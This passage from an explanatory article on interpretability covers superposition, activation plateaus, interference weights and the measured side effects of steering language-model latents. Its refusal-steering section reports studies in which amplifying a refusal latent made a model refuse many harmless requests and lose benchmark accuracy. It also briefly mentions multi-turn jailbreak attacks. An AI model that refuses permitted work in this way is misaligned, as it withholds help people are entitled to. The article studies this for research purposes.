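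They also recorded the fraction removed when the error reached half its final size. This fraction clustered around one half for the most damaging ablations, but for the mildest ones it was lower for some latents and higher for others. Miao and colleagues speculate that interference shifts the strengths of less important features towards or away from their thresholds. On this view, the network redistributes interference as it runs, which protects the features that matter most for the current input. They inferred this from the shapes of the curves without measuring the interference, and they studied one 3D model rather than a language model. If they are right, how large an edit can safely be would depend on the relative importance of the network's features for that input.

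### Normalisation

Language models rescale the activation vector to a standard length before each layer processes it. Every feature contributes to the vector's length, so changing one feature can rescale the others, even those whose directions don't overlap with it.

Suppose that an editor adds a vector $v$ perpendicular to the activation $h$ and equally long. By Pythagoras, the sum is $\sqrt{2}$ times as long as $h$. Rescaling divides everything by that extra factor, so any feature perpendicular to $v$ now reads $1/\sqrt{2}$, or about 0.71, of its former value. If $v$ is $c$ times as long as $h$, the factor is

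$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + c^2}} .$$

The shrinkage factor is 0.995 for $c = 0.1$, 0.89 for $c = 0.5$ and 0.45 for $c = 2$. The first-order estimate leaves out this shrinkage because for small $c$ the factor is about $1 - c^2/2$, which has no term proportional to $c$.

A steering vector usually has a fixed length, while activations vary in length from token to token, so $c$ varies too. The angle between $v$ and $h$ also matters. If $v$ is as long as $h$ and has a cosine of 0.5 with it, the factor is 0.58. If the cosine is −0.5, the sum is as long as $h$ and nothing shrinks. Even when all features shrink by the same factor, thresholds can make the effect uneven. At a factor of 0.71, a feature with a value of 0.6 falls to 0.42 and drops below a threshold of 0.5, while one with a value of 2 stays on.

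As the added vector gets longer, the layers receive less and less information about the original text. In preliminary tests, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026, *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*) moved an activation far along a straight line and found that, in some models, a block of layers came close to adding one constant vector to it. We would expect this if the layers were receiving little besides the direction of the line.

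### Activation plateaus

To study direction separately from length, researchers rotate the activation vector instead of adding to it. In *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) did this with GPT-2 small, an early language model with 768-dimensional activations. They took ten-token snippets of web text, rotated the last token's activation near the start of the model, and measured how much the predicted next-token probabilities changed.

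Rotating a real activation in a random direction barely changed the output until the angle reached about 40 degrees, which moves the vector by 68% of its own length. This region of tolerance around a real activation is called an activation plateau. Artificial activations drawn from a normal distribution had no plateau. An edit that stays inside a plateau seems to have no side effects because it barely changes the output at all.

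Heimersheim and Mendel suggested that plateaus are a sign of error correction. A network that computes with superposed features picks up a little interference at each step, which would build up from layer to layer if nothing removed it. The network could remove it by ignoring small changes along every feature direction. A random perturbation of length 1 spread evenly over 200 perpendicular features moves each by about 0.07, which a threshold can discard, while a perturbation of the same length along one feature moves that feature by 1.

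This explanation implies that feature directions should be unusually sensitive. As a rough test, they rotated activations towards other real activations, since the difference between two real activations should involve only a few hundred features. The output changed at smaller angles than with random directions. But in September 2024, Heimersheim added a note expressing less confidence in this result, because later work with a colleague, Lee, had found baseline effects that might largely explain the difference.

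Only the cause of the plateaus was in doubt. A commenter named Lawrence objected that a model that behaves correctly and represents features linearly would show these results even without superposition. Heimersheim agreed that the explanation need not involve superposition but maintained that some form of error correction was still necessary. The report also acknowledged that GPT-2 might simply behave strangely on activations unlike those it normally produces.

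### A better test of error correction

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, designed a test that depends less on the baseline. They compared candidate feature directions with mixtures of the same directions. They obtained some candidates by subtracting the average activations of matched prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". Others were the decoder directions of very active latents, or directions found by searching for the largest effect on a later layer. They rotated activations at an early layer and recorded the angle at which the change near the end of the model passed a set level.

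They then fitted a formula in which the response depends on $\sum_i w_i |\hat{f}_i \cdot v|^p$, where $v$ is the perturbation, $\hat{f}_i$ are the candidate directions and $w_i$ are their sensitivities. To leave the plateau, an even mixture of two equally sensitive directions must be as large as a perturbation along either direction alone if $p = 2$, and larger if $p > 2$. A quadratic response cannot single out more directions than the space has dimensions, so error correction that protects superposed features requires $p > 2$.

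In Gemma 2 9B, the average $p$ was 2.42 for the directions from matched prompts, 2.28 for the decoder directions and 2.21 for the directions found by searching. The average was 2.03 for random directions and 2.05 for differences between unrelated activations, which have the statistics of real activations but no common concept. The result for matched prompts held in five other models.

The effect is real but small. At $p = 2.3$, an even mixture has to be only about 5% larger than a pure direction to leave the plateau. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim think the true exponent is higher because their candidates are imperfect estimates of the features. In a toy model with known features, they found exponents of 3 to 3.4, which fell to between 2.3 and 2.6 when they deliberately misaligned the directions. They also point out that plateaus might occur because the model is generally robust, or because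 it tends to return unusual activations to the region that ordinary text occupies. And $p$ above 2 isn't enough to identify a feature, since a search for high exponents found directions that did not otherwise behave like features.

Under their formula, two perpendicular edits that each reach 80% of the size needed to leave the plateau would leave it when combined, since $2 \times 0.8^{2.3}$ is about 1.2. Two edits that each pass a test alone can therefore fail when applied together. The intended meanings may still combine sensibly. For example, when they steered Gemma 2 9B towards both poverty and femininity, it continued a neutral sentence with a story about a homeless woman.

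Finlayson and colleagues describe the same tolerance differently. They ran circles of activations through several layers and measured where the layers squeezed neighbouring points together or spread them apart. Real activations were in squeezed regions, which the team calls basins, separated by stretched barriers. On this account, an edit's effect fades if the edited activation stays within its basin and persists if it crosses into another. The distance to the barrier depends on the input.

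They tested this on Llama 3.1 8B by steering English text towards Chinese. With the best single strength, the model still produced a non-Chinese token 11.2% of the time on Wikipedia text. Choosing the best strength for each token, by looking at the results, cut that to 4.4%. So in more than half of the failures, the direction was adequate and only the strength was wrong for that token.

A method that picks the strength from the basins alone reduced the failures only to 10.6%. On other web text, its failure rate was 6.6%, compared with 8.2% for the best fixed strength and 3.9% for the best strength per token. The basins evidently explain part of why inputs need different strengths, but most of the variation remains unexplained.

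### How often does a latent have one stable effect?

These mechanisms show that an edit's effect can vary, but not how much it usually varies. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee et al., 2026) measured this variation directly with Feature-Effect Geometry Analysis (FEGA). The study used three kinds of sparse autoencoder, each with 65,536 latents, placed after layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B.

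For each context in which a latent is active, FEGA runs the rest of the model twice, once with the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activation and once with the same reconstruction but with the latent set to zero. The difference between the two sets of logits is the effect of removing the latent in that context. Using the reconstruction in both runs keeps its error out of the comparison, but FEGA then measures effects around the reconstruction, where the gradients may differ from those at the original activation.

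Up to 64 contexts give a cloud of effects for each latent. FEGA scales each effect to length one, so that only its direction counts, and calculates the average cosine between all pairs:

$$C = \frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_{a \neq b} v_a \cdot v_b ,$$

where $v_a$ is the scaled effect in context $a$ and $n$ is the number of contexts. If $C$ is at least 0.80, the latent has one stable effect, which Hoang and colleagues call a directed ray. When the deviations from a common direction are unrelated to one another, this cutoff allows each effect to lie about 27 degrees from that direction.

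If a latent fails this test, FEGA applies others in a fixed order. It checks whether the effects point in opposite directions along one line, whether they form up to four separate clusters, and whether they fit in a space of two to eight dimensions. It then checks whether they vary in only a few dimensions around their average. A latent that fails all these tests is labeled diffuse or gets no label. FEGA excludes latents with fewer than eight usable contexts.

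Hoang and colleagues applied FEGA to two groups of latents. The first group is associated with facts. They found it by training a mask to select the latents needed to change a city's country without changing its other attributes. The second group contains latents that were active on at least 90% of examples in tasks where the answer depends on the prompt. These tasks were copying from a sequence of random words, applying labels, completing rules about invented categories, and translating words.

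| Latents | Selected | Tested | Diffuse or no label | A few dimensions | One stable direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| City and country, ReLU autoencoder | 12,900 | 7,715 | 6,620 | 1,078 | 5 |
| City and country, TopK autoencoder | 2,828 | 1,167 | 718 | 424 | 14 |
| City and country, Matryoshka autoencoder | 3,654 | 1,750 | 1,211 | 530 | 6 |
| Prompt-dependent tasks, all three | 239 | 239 | 233 | 3 | 3 |

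The remaining 26 latents had effects that pointed both ways along a line or fell into clusters. Of the 10,632 factual latents tested, 25 (about 0.24%) had one stable direction. For the prompt-dependent tasks, 3 of 239 (1.3%) did, counting a latent once for each task and autoencoder in which it qualified. More of the factual latents met a looser standard of order, with 19% having effects confined to a few dimensions, compared with 1.3% of those from the prompt-dependent tasks.

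A latent without a stable direction can still be important. Removing nine latents together from the TopK autoencoder reduced accuracy on the labelling task from 100% to 18.4%, while removing nine others with similar activity left it at 93.6% on average. Some variation is also not a side effect. A latent that helps the model copy a word should raise the logit for "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another, so its effect would vary even without interference.

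There are other reasons not to read 0.24% as the share of latents that are safe to steer. The figure depends on the 0.80 cutoff, and FEGA gave no label to 56% of the factual latents it tested, some of which may have had moderately consistent effects. For the ReLU autoencoder, the mask selected a fifth of the dictionary, so many of those latents may have little to do with countries. All the results come from one layer of one small model, and from ablation rather than steering.

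FEGA also compares effects across the model's entire vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, so a latent can count as unstable because of its side effects alone. The developer who wants less French might find that ablating her latent lowers the scores of French words in every prompt she tries, but changes the scores of other words differently from one prompt to the next.

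## Do the connections between features interfere as well?

The effect of an edit changes with the text, but a model's weights don't, so the developer could try to use the weights alone to find which words and later features her French latent influences. For each possible target, she would multiply the matrices between the latent and that target. The resulting number is a virtual weight, the direct connection between the two.

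Suppose that a layer writes feature $i$ along $w_i$, a matrix $M$ carries the activation vector to a later layer, and that layer reads feature $k$ along $u_k$. The virtual weight from $i$ to $k$ is

$$V_{ki} = u_k \cdot (M w_i).$$

When feature $i$ is active at strength $f_i$, it adds $f_i V_{ki}$ to the readout of feature $k$. If $M$ leaves the vector unchanged and the later layer reads along the original directions, the table of virtual weights is the Gram matrix. The overlaps in the earlier sections are therefore the simplest example of how sharing dimensions creates connections between unrelated features.

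### How connections come to share weights

A matrix between two 2,304-dimensional activation vectors has about 5.3 million entries. Two layers with 65,536 features each, as in the earlier Gemma calculation, have about 4.3 billion possible connections between their features. That is about 809 connections for every matrix entry, so the network can't set them all independently. Chris Olah called this weight superposition in a short note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023*.

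To create a connection of strength $c$ from feature $i$ to feature $k$, the network can add the matrix $c\,u_k w_i^{\top}$ to $M$. This matrix measures how much of $w_i$ a vector contains and writes $c$ times that amount along $u_k$. But any feature $j$ that overlaps with $i$ also contains some of $w_i$, and any target $l$ that overlaps with $k$ picks up some of $u_k$. The same addition therefore creates a connection from $j$ to $l$ of strength

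$$c\,(w_i \cdot w_j)(u_k \cdot u_l),$$

which is $c$ times the overlap between the sources times the overlap between the targets.

For example, suppose that both layers have three feature directions 120 degrees apart, and the network stores one connection of strength 1 from feature 1 to the later feature 1. The virtual weights are then:

| Source | To later feature 1 | To later feature 2 | To later feature 3 |
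|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Feature 2 | −0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Feature 3 | −0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

One intended connection has produced eight others. Feature 2 now excites the later feature 3, although the stored connection involves neither of them.

Each of these leaks is tiny in a large model. If the overlaps are 0.02, a connection leaks only 0.0004 of its strength into another that shares neither its source nor its target. But the leaks add up. If the 65,536 directions at each layer were random and each feature had 15 real connections of strength 1, stored by the rule above, the leaks would give a typical unrelated pair a connection of about 0.45, positive or negative. More than 50 million unrelated pairs would have a positive connection stronger than 1, compared with fewer than a million real connections. Training can probably produce better weights than this rule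 does, but the calculation shows why the strongest connections in the table may not be the meaningful ones.

Weights can also interfere constructively, as the 2023 note points out. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) describe a network that must double two features that share one dimension with opposite signs. Multiplying the shared number by 2 doubles both features, so one weight serves both connections perfectly. The storage rule above would add the two contributions, giving a weight of 4. Olah and colleagues therefore suspect that stored weights sometimes combine more like a maximum than a sum. If so, the original connections will be harder to recover with compressed sensing, which assumes a sum.

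### Two definitions of an interference weight

Olah and colleagues give two definitions, which can disagree about the same connection.

One compares the observed virtual weights with ideal weights, roughly the ones that the network would have if it could train every connection between features separately. Interference is the difference:

$$V_{\text{observed}} = V_{\text{ideal}} + V_{\text{interference}} .$$

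The other definition uses the loss, the quantity that training reduces. It classifies a virtual weight by the change in loss, $\Delta L$, when only that weight is removed. The weight is real if the loss rises, and interference if the loss falls or stays the same.

Suppose a connection has an ideal weight of 1 and an observed weight of 0.8. Under the ideal-weight definition, it contains −0.2 of interference. Under the loss definition, the whole weight is real if removing it raises the loss. The two definitions also treat missing connections differently. If the ideal weight is 0.5 but the observed weight is zero because the network had no room to store the connection, the interference is −0.5 under the ideal-weight definition, while under the loss definition there is no weight to remove.

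The loss definition tests one weight at a time, so the result for each weight depends on all the others. If two useless connections cancel exactly, removing either one may raise the loss, so both would look real.

### Two toy networks

Olah and colleagues reinterpreted the original toy model of superposition to study interference weights where the right answer is known. The model's output is $\mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top} W x + b)$, so $W^{\top} W$ is a table of connections from input features to output features. The task is to copy each feature, which requires only the connection from each feature to itself. The model had 100 features in 20 dimensions, with each feature active 2% of the time. It therefore had 100 of these self-connections and 9,900 other connections that the task doesn't need.

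They trained this network twice from different random seeds and plotted the weights of one run against those of the other. The real weights were clearly positive in both runs, while the interference weights in one run were unrelated to those in the other. With longer training, the real weights agreed perfectly. The interference weights became more structured but still disagreed. We would expect this if the real weights come from the task and the interference weights come from how each run happened to arrange its features.

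The plots resemble earlier ones from a language model. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) used a sparse autoencoder to extract features from a one-layer transformer, the type of network behind current language models. It plotted the connections from features to output words and compared those connections in two separately trained models. The Anthropic team had been concerned about interference weights since before Elhage and colleagues published their toy model, but much of its thinking on the subject grew out of the 2023 results. The real weights in the copying task are mostly larger than the rest, so someone could find them by discarding small weights, but the real and interfering weights of the language model's feature for base64 (a way of encoding data as text) overlapped in size.

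To reproduce that overlap, Olah and colleagues built a second toy model with 128 features in 16 dimensions. Its task is to imitate a layer $\mathrm{ReLU}(Ax + v)$, where $A$ is a matrix of random connections and $v$ is −0.1 for every output. They divided the features into eight blocks of 16, allowed connections only within a block, and filled in about a tenth of those, which gave about 205 real connections out of 16,384. Each input feature was active 30% of the time, and the network used separate matrices to compress the features and read them back.

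In this model many interference weights were as large as real ones, so no cutoff on size could separate them. Olah and colleagues needed some tuning to produce this result, and they could not find a setting where the overlap survived full training. They prefer undertrained models because those look more like real language models, but this choice means we can't use the toy results to predict how much overlap a real one would have. They ask readers to treat the note as very preliminary.

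Another toy experiment, described in an appendix, used correlated features. The features were divided into two sets of 100, and each input activated two features from one set and none from the other. Connections between the two sets varied more than those within a set, and some were very large and negative. The strongest interference was between features that never occur together, so it did no harm during training.

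### Interference in a trained language model

Unlike a toy model with a known task, a language model has no known set of ideal connections, so Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) use the loss definition in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*. They trained a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters on about 98 million tokens of English text and code. The model has activation vectors of 256 numbers, a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and a context limit of 1,024 tokens. They left out normalisation so that the direct connections don't change with the length of the activation vector.

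The model has two main parts. The first, attention, uses four separate units called heads to move information from earlier tokens to the current one. The second, a layer of 1,024 neurons, then processes the result. Because single neurons are often polysemantic, Turner and colleagues replaced them with a transcoder with 4,096 latents. A transcoder is similar to a sparse autoencoder, but it predicts a layer's output from its input. They added the transcoder's errors back in, so the expanded model reproduces the original's output.

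Multiplying out all the matrices produces six families of virtual weights:

| Connection | Number of weights |
|---|---|
| Current token or position to output logit | 21.0 million |
| Current token or position to latent | 21.0 million |
| Latent to output logit | 16.8 million |
| Attended token or position to output logit, through a head | 83.9 million |
| Attended token or position to latent, through a head | 83.9 million |
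| Token or position to another, setting how much a head attends | 104.9 million |

The total is about 331 million, over 100 times the number of parameters in the original model. The direct connections from tokens to logits are especially useful as evidence because the input and output tokens are known exactly, so no error in a dictionary of latents can explain any interference between them.

In the main example, the model has read the word "ACETYLCHOLINE" through the token "IN", and the correct next token is "E". The strongest direct connection from "IN" to any output token raises the logit of "utions". But "utions" never follows "IN" in the training data, so this connection can only make the predictions worse. Turner and colleagues say that, to their knowledge, nobody had previously demonstrated such a weight in a trained transformer by measuring its effect on the training loss.

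The model still predicts "E" because it adds up the scores from three routes, and "E" has the highest total. The direct route gives its highest score to "Mrs", the route through attention to "ely", and the route through the neurons to "ATION", but all three also give "E" a fairly high score. A connection can therefore be strong and wrong without changing the model's answer.

### Effectiveness and helpfulness

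To find out which weights matter, Turner and colleagues measured their effectiveness (how much a weight changes the model's predictions) and helpfulness (whether the change makes the predictions better or worse).

Write $a$ for the list of amounts that a weight adds to each logit on a given input, and $p$ for the model's predicted probabilities. The effectiveness of weight $w$ is

$$\mathrm{fisher}(w) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Var}_p(a)\big], \qquad \mathrm{Var}_p(a) = \sum_k p_k a_k^2 - \Big(\sum_k p_k a_k\Big)^2 .$$

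The average covers about 537 million tokens of ordinary text. The formula approximates the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how much two lists of probabilities differ) between the model's predictions with and without the weight. It uses a variance because adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the probabilities. The name comes from Fisher information, which describes how sensitive the probabilities are to small changes in the logits.

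For a weight that leads to a single logit $j$, the formula reduces to

$$\mathrm{fisher}(w) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,w^2\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[s^2\,p_j(1-p_j)\big],$$

where $s$ is the strength of the source. The factor $p_j(1-p_j)$ is nearly zero when token $j$ is very unlikely. Suppose that one weight adds 2 to the logit of a token with a probability of 1 in 100,000, and another adds 0.5 to the logit of a token with a probability of 30%. On an input where both sources are active, the smaller weight is about 1,300 times as effective.

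Helpfulness is the average rise in loss when the weight is removed. For a weight that leads to a single logit, Turner and colleagues derive an exact formula:

$$\mathrm{helpfulness}(w) = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\log\!\big(1 - p_j(1 - e^{-sw})\big) + s w\,\mathbf{1}_{j=t}\Big].$$

The last term is nonzero only when $j$ is the true next token $t$. If $w$ is positive, the logarithm is negative and the last term is positive. Since "utions" never follows "IN", the last term is always zero for that connection, so the connection's helpfulness must be negative.

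A single weight usually helps on some tokens and hurts on others, so finding the sign of its average effect takes a lot of text. Turner and colleagues used a billion tokens per estimate for most of the weights they sampled. Measuring helpfulness for every weight would take too much compute even in this tiny model, whereas a single pass through the text gives the effectiveness of all of them.

Mathematically, we should expect effective weights to be mostly helpful. If the model's probabilities matched the true frequencies exactly, removing any weight would raise the average loss by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is never negative. A weight can therefore be harmful only where the predictions are wrong. Training corrects large errors first, because they add the most to the loss, and does little to correct a connection that barely affects the output.

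The measurements fit this account. The connection from "IN" to "utions" is about a thousandth as effective as the most effective connections from "IN". Sorting by effectiveness instead of size moves "E" up to second place, behind "T", which follows "IN" more often than "E" does. In a sample of 1,111 weights from all six families, the least effective had almost no effect on the loss, the moderately effective were a mix of helpful and harmful, and the most effective were all helpful. Within each family, the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one.

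Size was a much less reliable guide, although it sometimes worked. One latent responds to Chinese text, and its strongest positive connections, which are helpful, are to Chinese punctuation and fragments of Chinese characters. But another latent responds mainly to word endings in European languages, especially French, and its strongest connections are to tokens in Arabic script. Sorting by effectiveness moves the Arabic tokens down the list, but some harmful connections remain among the helpful ones near the top.

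The table can also be misread when contributions cancel, as they do for a latent that fires on line breaks. The connections that matter are negative ones from other whitespace tokens, which stop the latent from firing on them. Its strongest positive connections come from positions in the text, but position also reaches the latent through attention. These two contributions almost cancel, leaving a roughly constant amount, so the positive connections alone could wrongly suggest that the latent detects where a line break should be. Finding out what one connection does can therefore require checking what the others add.

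### How many connections matter?

If most virtual weights were interference, removing them might leave a short list of real connections to read. Turner and colleagues tested this by removing weights, starting with the least effective, and measuring the loss on text kept out of training.

| Share of weights removed | Rise in loss (nats) |
|---|---|
| 45% | 0.0001 |
| 70% | 0.011 |
| 85% | 0.070 |

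Loss is measured in nats. A rise of 0.01 nats means the model typically gives the correct token about 1% less probability, and a rise of 0.07 means about 7% less. The trained model's loss is 3.38, against 8.32 for random guessing, so removing 85% of the virtual weights undoes only about 1.4% of the improvement from training. Removing the smallest weights instead raised the loss far more at every level of removal.

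The remaining 15% is still about 50 million weights, 17 times the number of parameters in the original model. Removing 99% of the weights leaves roughly as many as the original model has parameters, but performance suffers badly.

Better filtering may not help much. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% had positive average helpfulness. Many of those averages were too small to distinguish from zero, but even the clearly helpful weights made up tens of percent of the sample. But the helpful weights vary enormously in importance. By summing the positive helpfulness values of individual weights, Turner and colleagues estimate that keeping 2.4% of all weights would preserve 90% of the total and keeping 13.6% would preserve 99%. These estimates ignore interactions between weights, which could matter a great deal when hundreds of millions of them are removed.

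They conclude that the model is still dense when described in terms of tokens and latents, but suspect that a different description would need fewer connections. For example, if many connections exist because one set of words tends to follow another, a single connection between two parts of speech might replace thousands between individual words. So a helpful weight may not be a separate thing the model learned. The numbers also come from one very small model whose loss was still falling when training stopped, and a larger model might waste fewer or more of its connections.

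### Estimating effectiveness in larger models

Neither definition of interference is practical for a large model. Ten million features have 100 trillion ordered pairs, far too many to test each connection by removing it. Even effectiveness takes too much computation for connections between internal features, because calculating it requires tracing each connection through to the output.

Cheaper measures multiply the virtual weight by a statistic about how often its source and target are active together. Expected residual attribution (ERA) is the average amount that the source adds to the target, counting only the tokens where the target is active:

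$$\mathrm{ERA}_{ki} = V_{ki}\,\mathbb{E}\big[z_i\,\mathbf{1}_{z_k > 0}\big].$$

Here $z_i$ and $z_k$ are the strengths of the source and target latents. Target-weighted expected residual attribution (TWERA) gives more weight to tokens where the target is strongly active, because weak activations often have little to do with a latent's main meaning:

$$\mathrm{TWERA}_{ki} = V_{ki}\,\frac{\mathbb{E}[z_i z_k]}{\mathbb{E}[z_k]} .$$

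If two latents are never active together, both measures are zero, no matter how strong the virtual weight is. TWERA contains the same average product $\mathbb{E}[z_i z_k]$ that Costa and Tolooshams use to define effective interference between two overlapping directions. An earlier Anthropic study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial language model, found many virtual weights between features that were never active together across millions of tokens. The team suspected these were interference weights but had no further evidence.

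Both measures miss some connections that work by suppression. If a source always switches its target off, the two are never active together, and the connection scores zero even though it does something important. When Turner and colleagues calculate effectiveness, they avoid this by removing the weight, recomputing whether the target would fire, and counting the difference.

Otherwise, they found that effectiveness and a version of expected attribution gave similar results in their small model. Olah and colleagues had also tried expected attribution, its target-weighted form and a count of how often each weight has an effect on their toy models. They counted a weight as real if removing it raised the loss by more than 0.0001. The heuristics looked much more promising when judged by how much of the total benefit they recovered than by how many real weights they found, since missing a weight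 that hardly matters loses little of that benefit.

### What interference weights mean for edits

Olah and colleagues think it quite likely that researchers can ignore interference weights when studying whether a model is aligned (whether its aims match what its developers intended). Interference weights don't help reduce the loss, so training would not have favored mechanisms built from them. But the team is not fully convinced and says the claim needs serious scrutiny. They offer a weaker version, in which interference weights matter much less than real ones. They point out that interference weights are still genuine connections in the model, and mention a hypothesis that they help cause adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model fail.

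Even if they are right about alignment, the argument doesn't apply to editing. Effectiveness, helpfulness, ERA and TWERA are all averages over ordinary text, and steering can activate a feature in text where it never normally occurs. A connection that scores near zero on all four may then affect the output. This is an inference from the formulas, since the experiments on the small transformer removed weights without steering the model.

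Suppose the developer's French latent has a virtual weight of 0.5 to an Arabic word. In French text that word has a probability of about 1 in 10 million, so the connection has almost no effect there, and any of the filters above would discard it. She steers against French by subtracting 5 units of the latent from every input, which lowers the Arabic word's logit by 2.5. This makes no visible difference in French text, but in Arabic text it lowers the word's probability from 10% to 0.9% if nothing else changes.

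In the toy model with two sets of features, the largest interference weights were between features that never occur together, which suggests that this problem could be common.

Subtracting the latent's contribution is safer in this respect, because it can't affect Arabic text unless the latent already fires there. The averages are therefore a better guide to ablation than to steering. But an ablation can still increase an interference weight's effect. For example, the connection from "IN" to "utions" does little harm because other contributions keep "utions" improbable. Removing a latent that supplies one of those contributions would make "utions" more likely, and the unwanted connection would then affect the output more.

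To look for side effects of steering, the developer should therefore keep the connections that a researcher reading the model's mechanisms would filter out. For direct connections to logits, she can also adapt the effectiveness formula. Steering adds $\alpha w$ to logit $j$ on every token, so for small edits the direct effect through that connection is about

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\alpha^2 w^2\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[p_j(1-p_j)\big],$$

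with the average taken over all the text on which she plans to use the edited model, including text without any French. In a model with many layers, this covers only the direct route to the output. It leaves out every effect that passes through later features, as well as normalisation, which the small transformer doesn't have.

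## What side effects have been measured in language models?

The calculations so far suggest where side effects might appear, but only experiments can show how large they are. To interpret such an experiment, a reader needs to know how strong the edit was, how much the intended behaviour changed, what else changed, and how an alternative to the edit performed on the same tests.

### Turning up refusal

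Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, but people can often get round this training with cleverly worded prompts. In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) tried to strengthen refusal in Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, by amplifying a single latent. Their autoencoder had 24,576 latents and read the activations after the sixth layer.

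To find the latent, they started with one prompt, a request for a manual on making petrol bombs. Fewer than 100 latents fired on at least two tokens of the model's refusal. They clamped candidates to 12 on a sample of 250 prompts and picked the one that raised refusals most consistently. In the main tests they clamped it to 10 or 12 throughout. They added the autoencoder's error term back, so a poor reconstruction can't explain the results.

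They compared this edit with two others. The first was a system prompt, a standing instruction to consider safety before answering. The second was attention steering, which made 64 of the model's attention heads focus more on that instruction.

| Test | No steering | Latent at 10 | Latent at 12 | System prompt | Attention steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses harmful prompts (WildGuard) | 58.3% | 90.7% | 96.0% | 69.5% | 91.6% |
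| Refuses harmless prompts (WildGuard) | 6.0% | 40.6% | 68.4% | 18.1% | 56.4% |
| Multi-turn attacks that succeed (Crescendo) | 55.9% | 42.7% | 32.6% | 29.4% | 67.7% |
| Exam questions correct (MMLU) | 68.8% | 58.6% | 36.0% | 68.0% | 56.3% |
| Score on common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 65.0% | 60.1% | 53.8% | 67.2% | 63.8% |
| School maths problems correct (GSM8K) | 82.5% | 70.0% | 35.6% | 83.5% | 69.1% |

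The steered model refused many more harmful prompts, but it also refused many more harmless ones. Without steering, its refusal rate was 52 percentage points higher for harmful prompts than for harmless ones. Setting the latent to 10 left this gap almost unchanged at 50 points, but setting it to 12 reduced the gap to 28 points, which means the model became worse at telling the two kinds of prompt apart.

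The lower benchmark scores are harder to explain. O'Brien and colleagues found no refusals among the model's benchmark answers, so the model was getting more questions wrong. Accuracy fell in every category of MMLU, including mathematics, and the steered model chose option C far more often than any other. Guessing would score 25% on MMLU's four-option questions, and at a setting of 12 the model had lost about three quarters of its advantage over guessing.

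The damage also grew much faster than the edit. Raising the clamp from 10 to 12 makes the added vector 20% longer where the latent is normally inactive, but the drop in MMLU score grew from 10 to 33 points, and the drop in GSM8K score from 13 to 47. We would expect this if the larger edit pushed many readouts past their thresholds, but O'Brien and colleagues did not look inside the model for a cause and describe their observations as entirely phenomenological.

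The damage from amplifying the refusal latent seems to come from this kind of steering in general, rather than from refusal in particular. Researchers tested whether refusal is entangled with general ability, which would mean that a safer model has to be less capable. They amplified a latent for Western philosophy, which has no obvious connection with safety. Benchmark scores could fall even further than with the refusal latent, and in one answer the model claimed that Alan Turing created the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles.

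A smaller experiment on Llama 3.1 8B gave similar results. Clamping a refusal latent to 2.5 raised refusals of harmful prompts from 59.8% to 80.0% and lowered the MMLU score from 68.0% to 59.1%. The GSM8K score reportedly fell from 78.9% to 60.65%, but the published results give the same figure for refusals of harmless prompts on another test, so one may be a copying error.

The system prompt barely changed the benchmark scores. It protected slightly better than either latent setting against multi-turn attacks, but less well against single harmful prompts. Attention steering, which doesn't add any latent's direction to the activations, lowered MMLU and GSM8K scores about as much as setting the latent to 10. The main experiments don't include the most direct control for the latent, a random direction of the same length. It would show how much of the damage comes merely from pushing the activations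 a long way.

### Steering social bias

In an earlier demonstration on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, Anthropic's researchers increased the activation of a latent that responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, and the model talked about the bridge. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) used latents related to social bias. *Appendix to "Evaluating Feature Steering"* (Durmus et al., 2024) includes some of the test prompts and the model's answers. One prompt asks the model to complete the sentence "I asked the nurse a question, and". Without steering, the nurse is "she" in some completions and "he" in others. The experimenters then adjusted a latent labelled "gender bias awareness" to see how the answers changed.

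O'Brien and colleagues, who worked independently at about the same time as the Anthropic study, say that both studies reached a similar conclusion, that steering can produce the desired behaviour but can also lower overall performance. They also credit the Anthropic study with showing that a latent's label can describe the text on which the latent fires and still fail to predict the effects of steering it. The developer therefore can't tell from the label "French" alone what will happen when she turns that latent down.

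Later work on social bias suggests that the side effects depend on how the model was trained. In *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity*, a 2025 ICML workshop paper, Raedler, Li and colleagues compared pretrained models, which have only learned to predict text, with fine-tuned models, which have had further training. Steering suppressed stereotyped outputs in the pretrained models, as intended, but mainly suppressed unrelated outputs in the fine-tuned ones.

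If this result holds widely, testing an edit on a pretrained model could be misleading about its effects on the fine-tuned model that people use. Raedler and colleagues hypothesize that fine-tuning makes activations more anisotropic, or less evenly spread across directions, which makes steering less precise.

### How an average score can hide a side effect

Raedler and colleagues also found that aggregate scores hid the problem. To see how this can happen, suppose a model completes sentences about nurses with a stereotype 50% of the time, the opposite of the stereotype 30% of the time, and something unrelated 20% of the time. A common kind of bias score excludes the unrelated completions and measures the stereotyped share of the rest, which is 62.5%.

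If steering halves the unrelated completions to 10% and the other two kinds grow in proportion, to 56.25% and 33.75%, the edit changes one completion in ten but not the balance it was meant to change. The bias score therefore stays at 62.5%.

An edit can cause a large loss in one subject while barely changing the average score. If a benchmark has 50 subjects of equal size and an edit lowers accuracy in one of them by 40 points, the overall score falls by only 0.8 points. On a test of 1,000 questions, a model with a true accuracy of 70% will often score 1.5 points higher or lower by chance, so a tester could dismiss the fall as noise.

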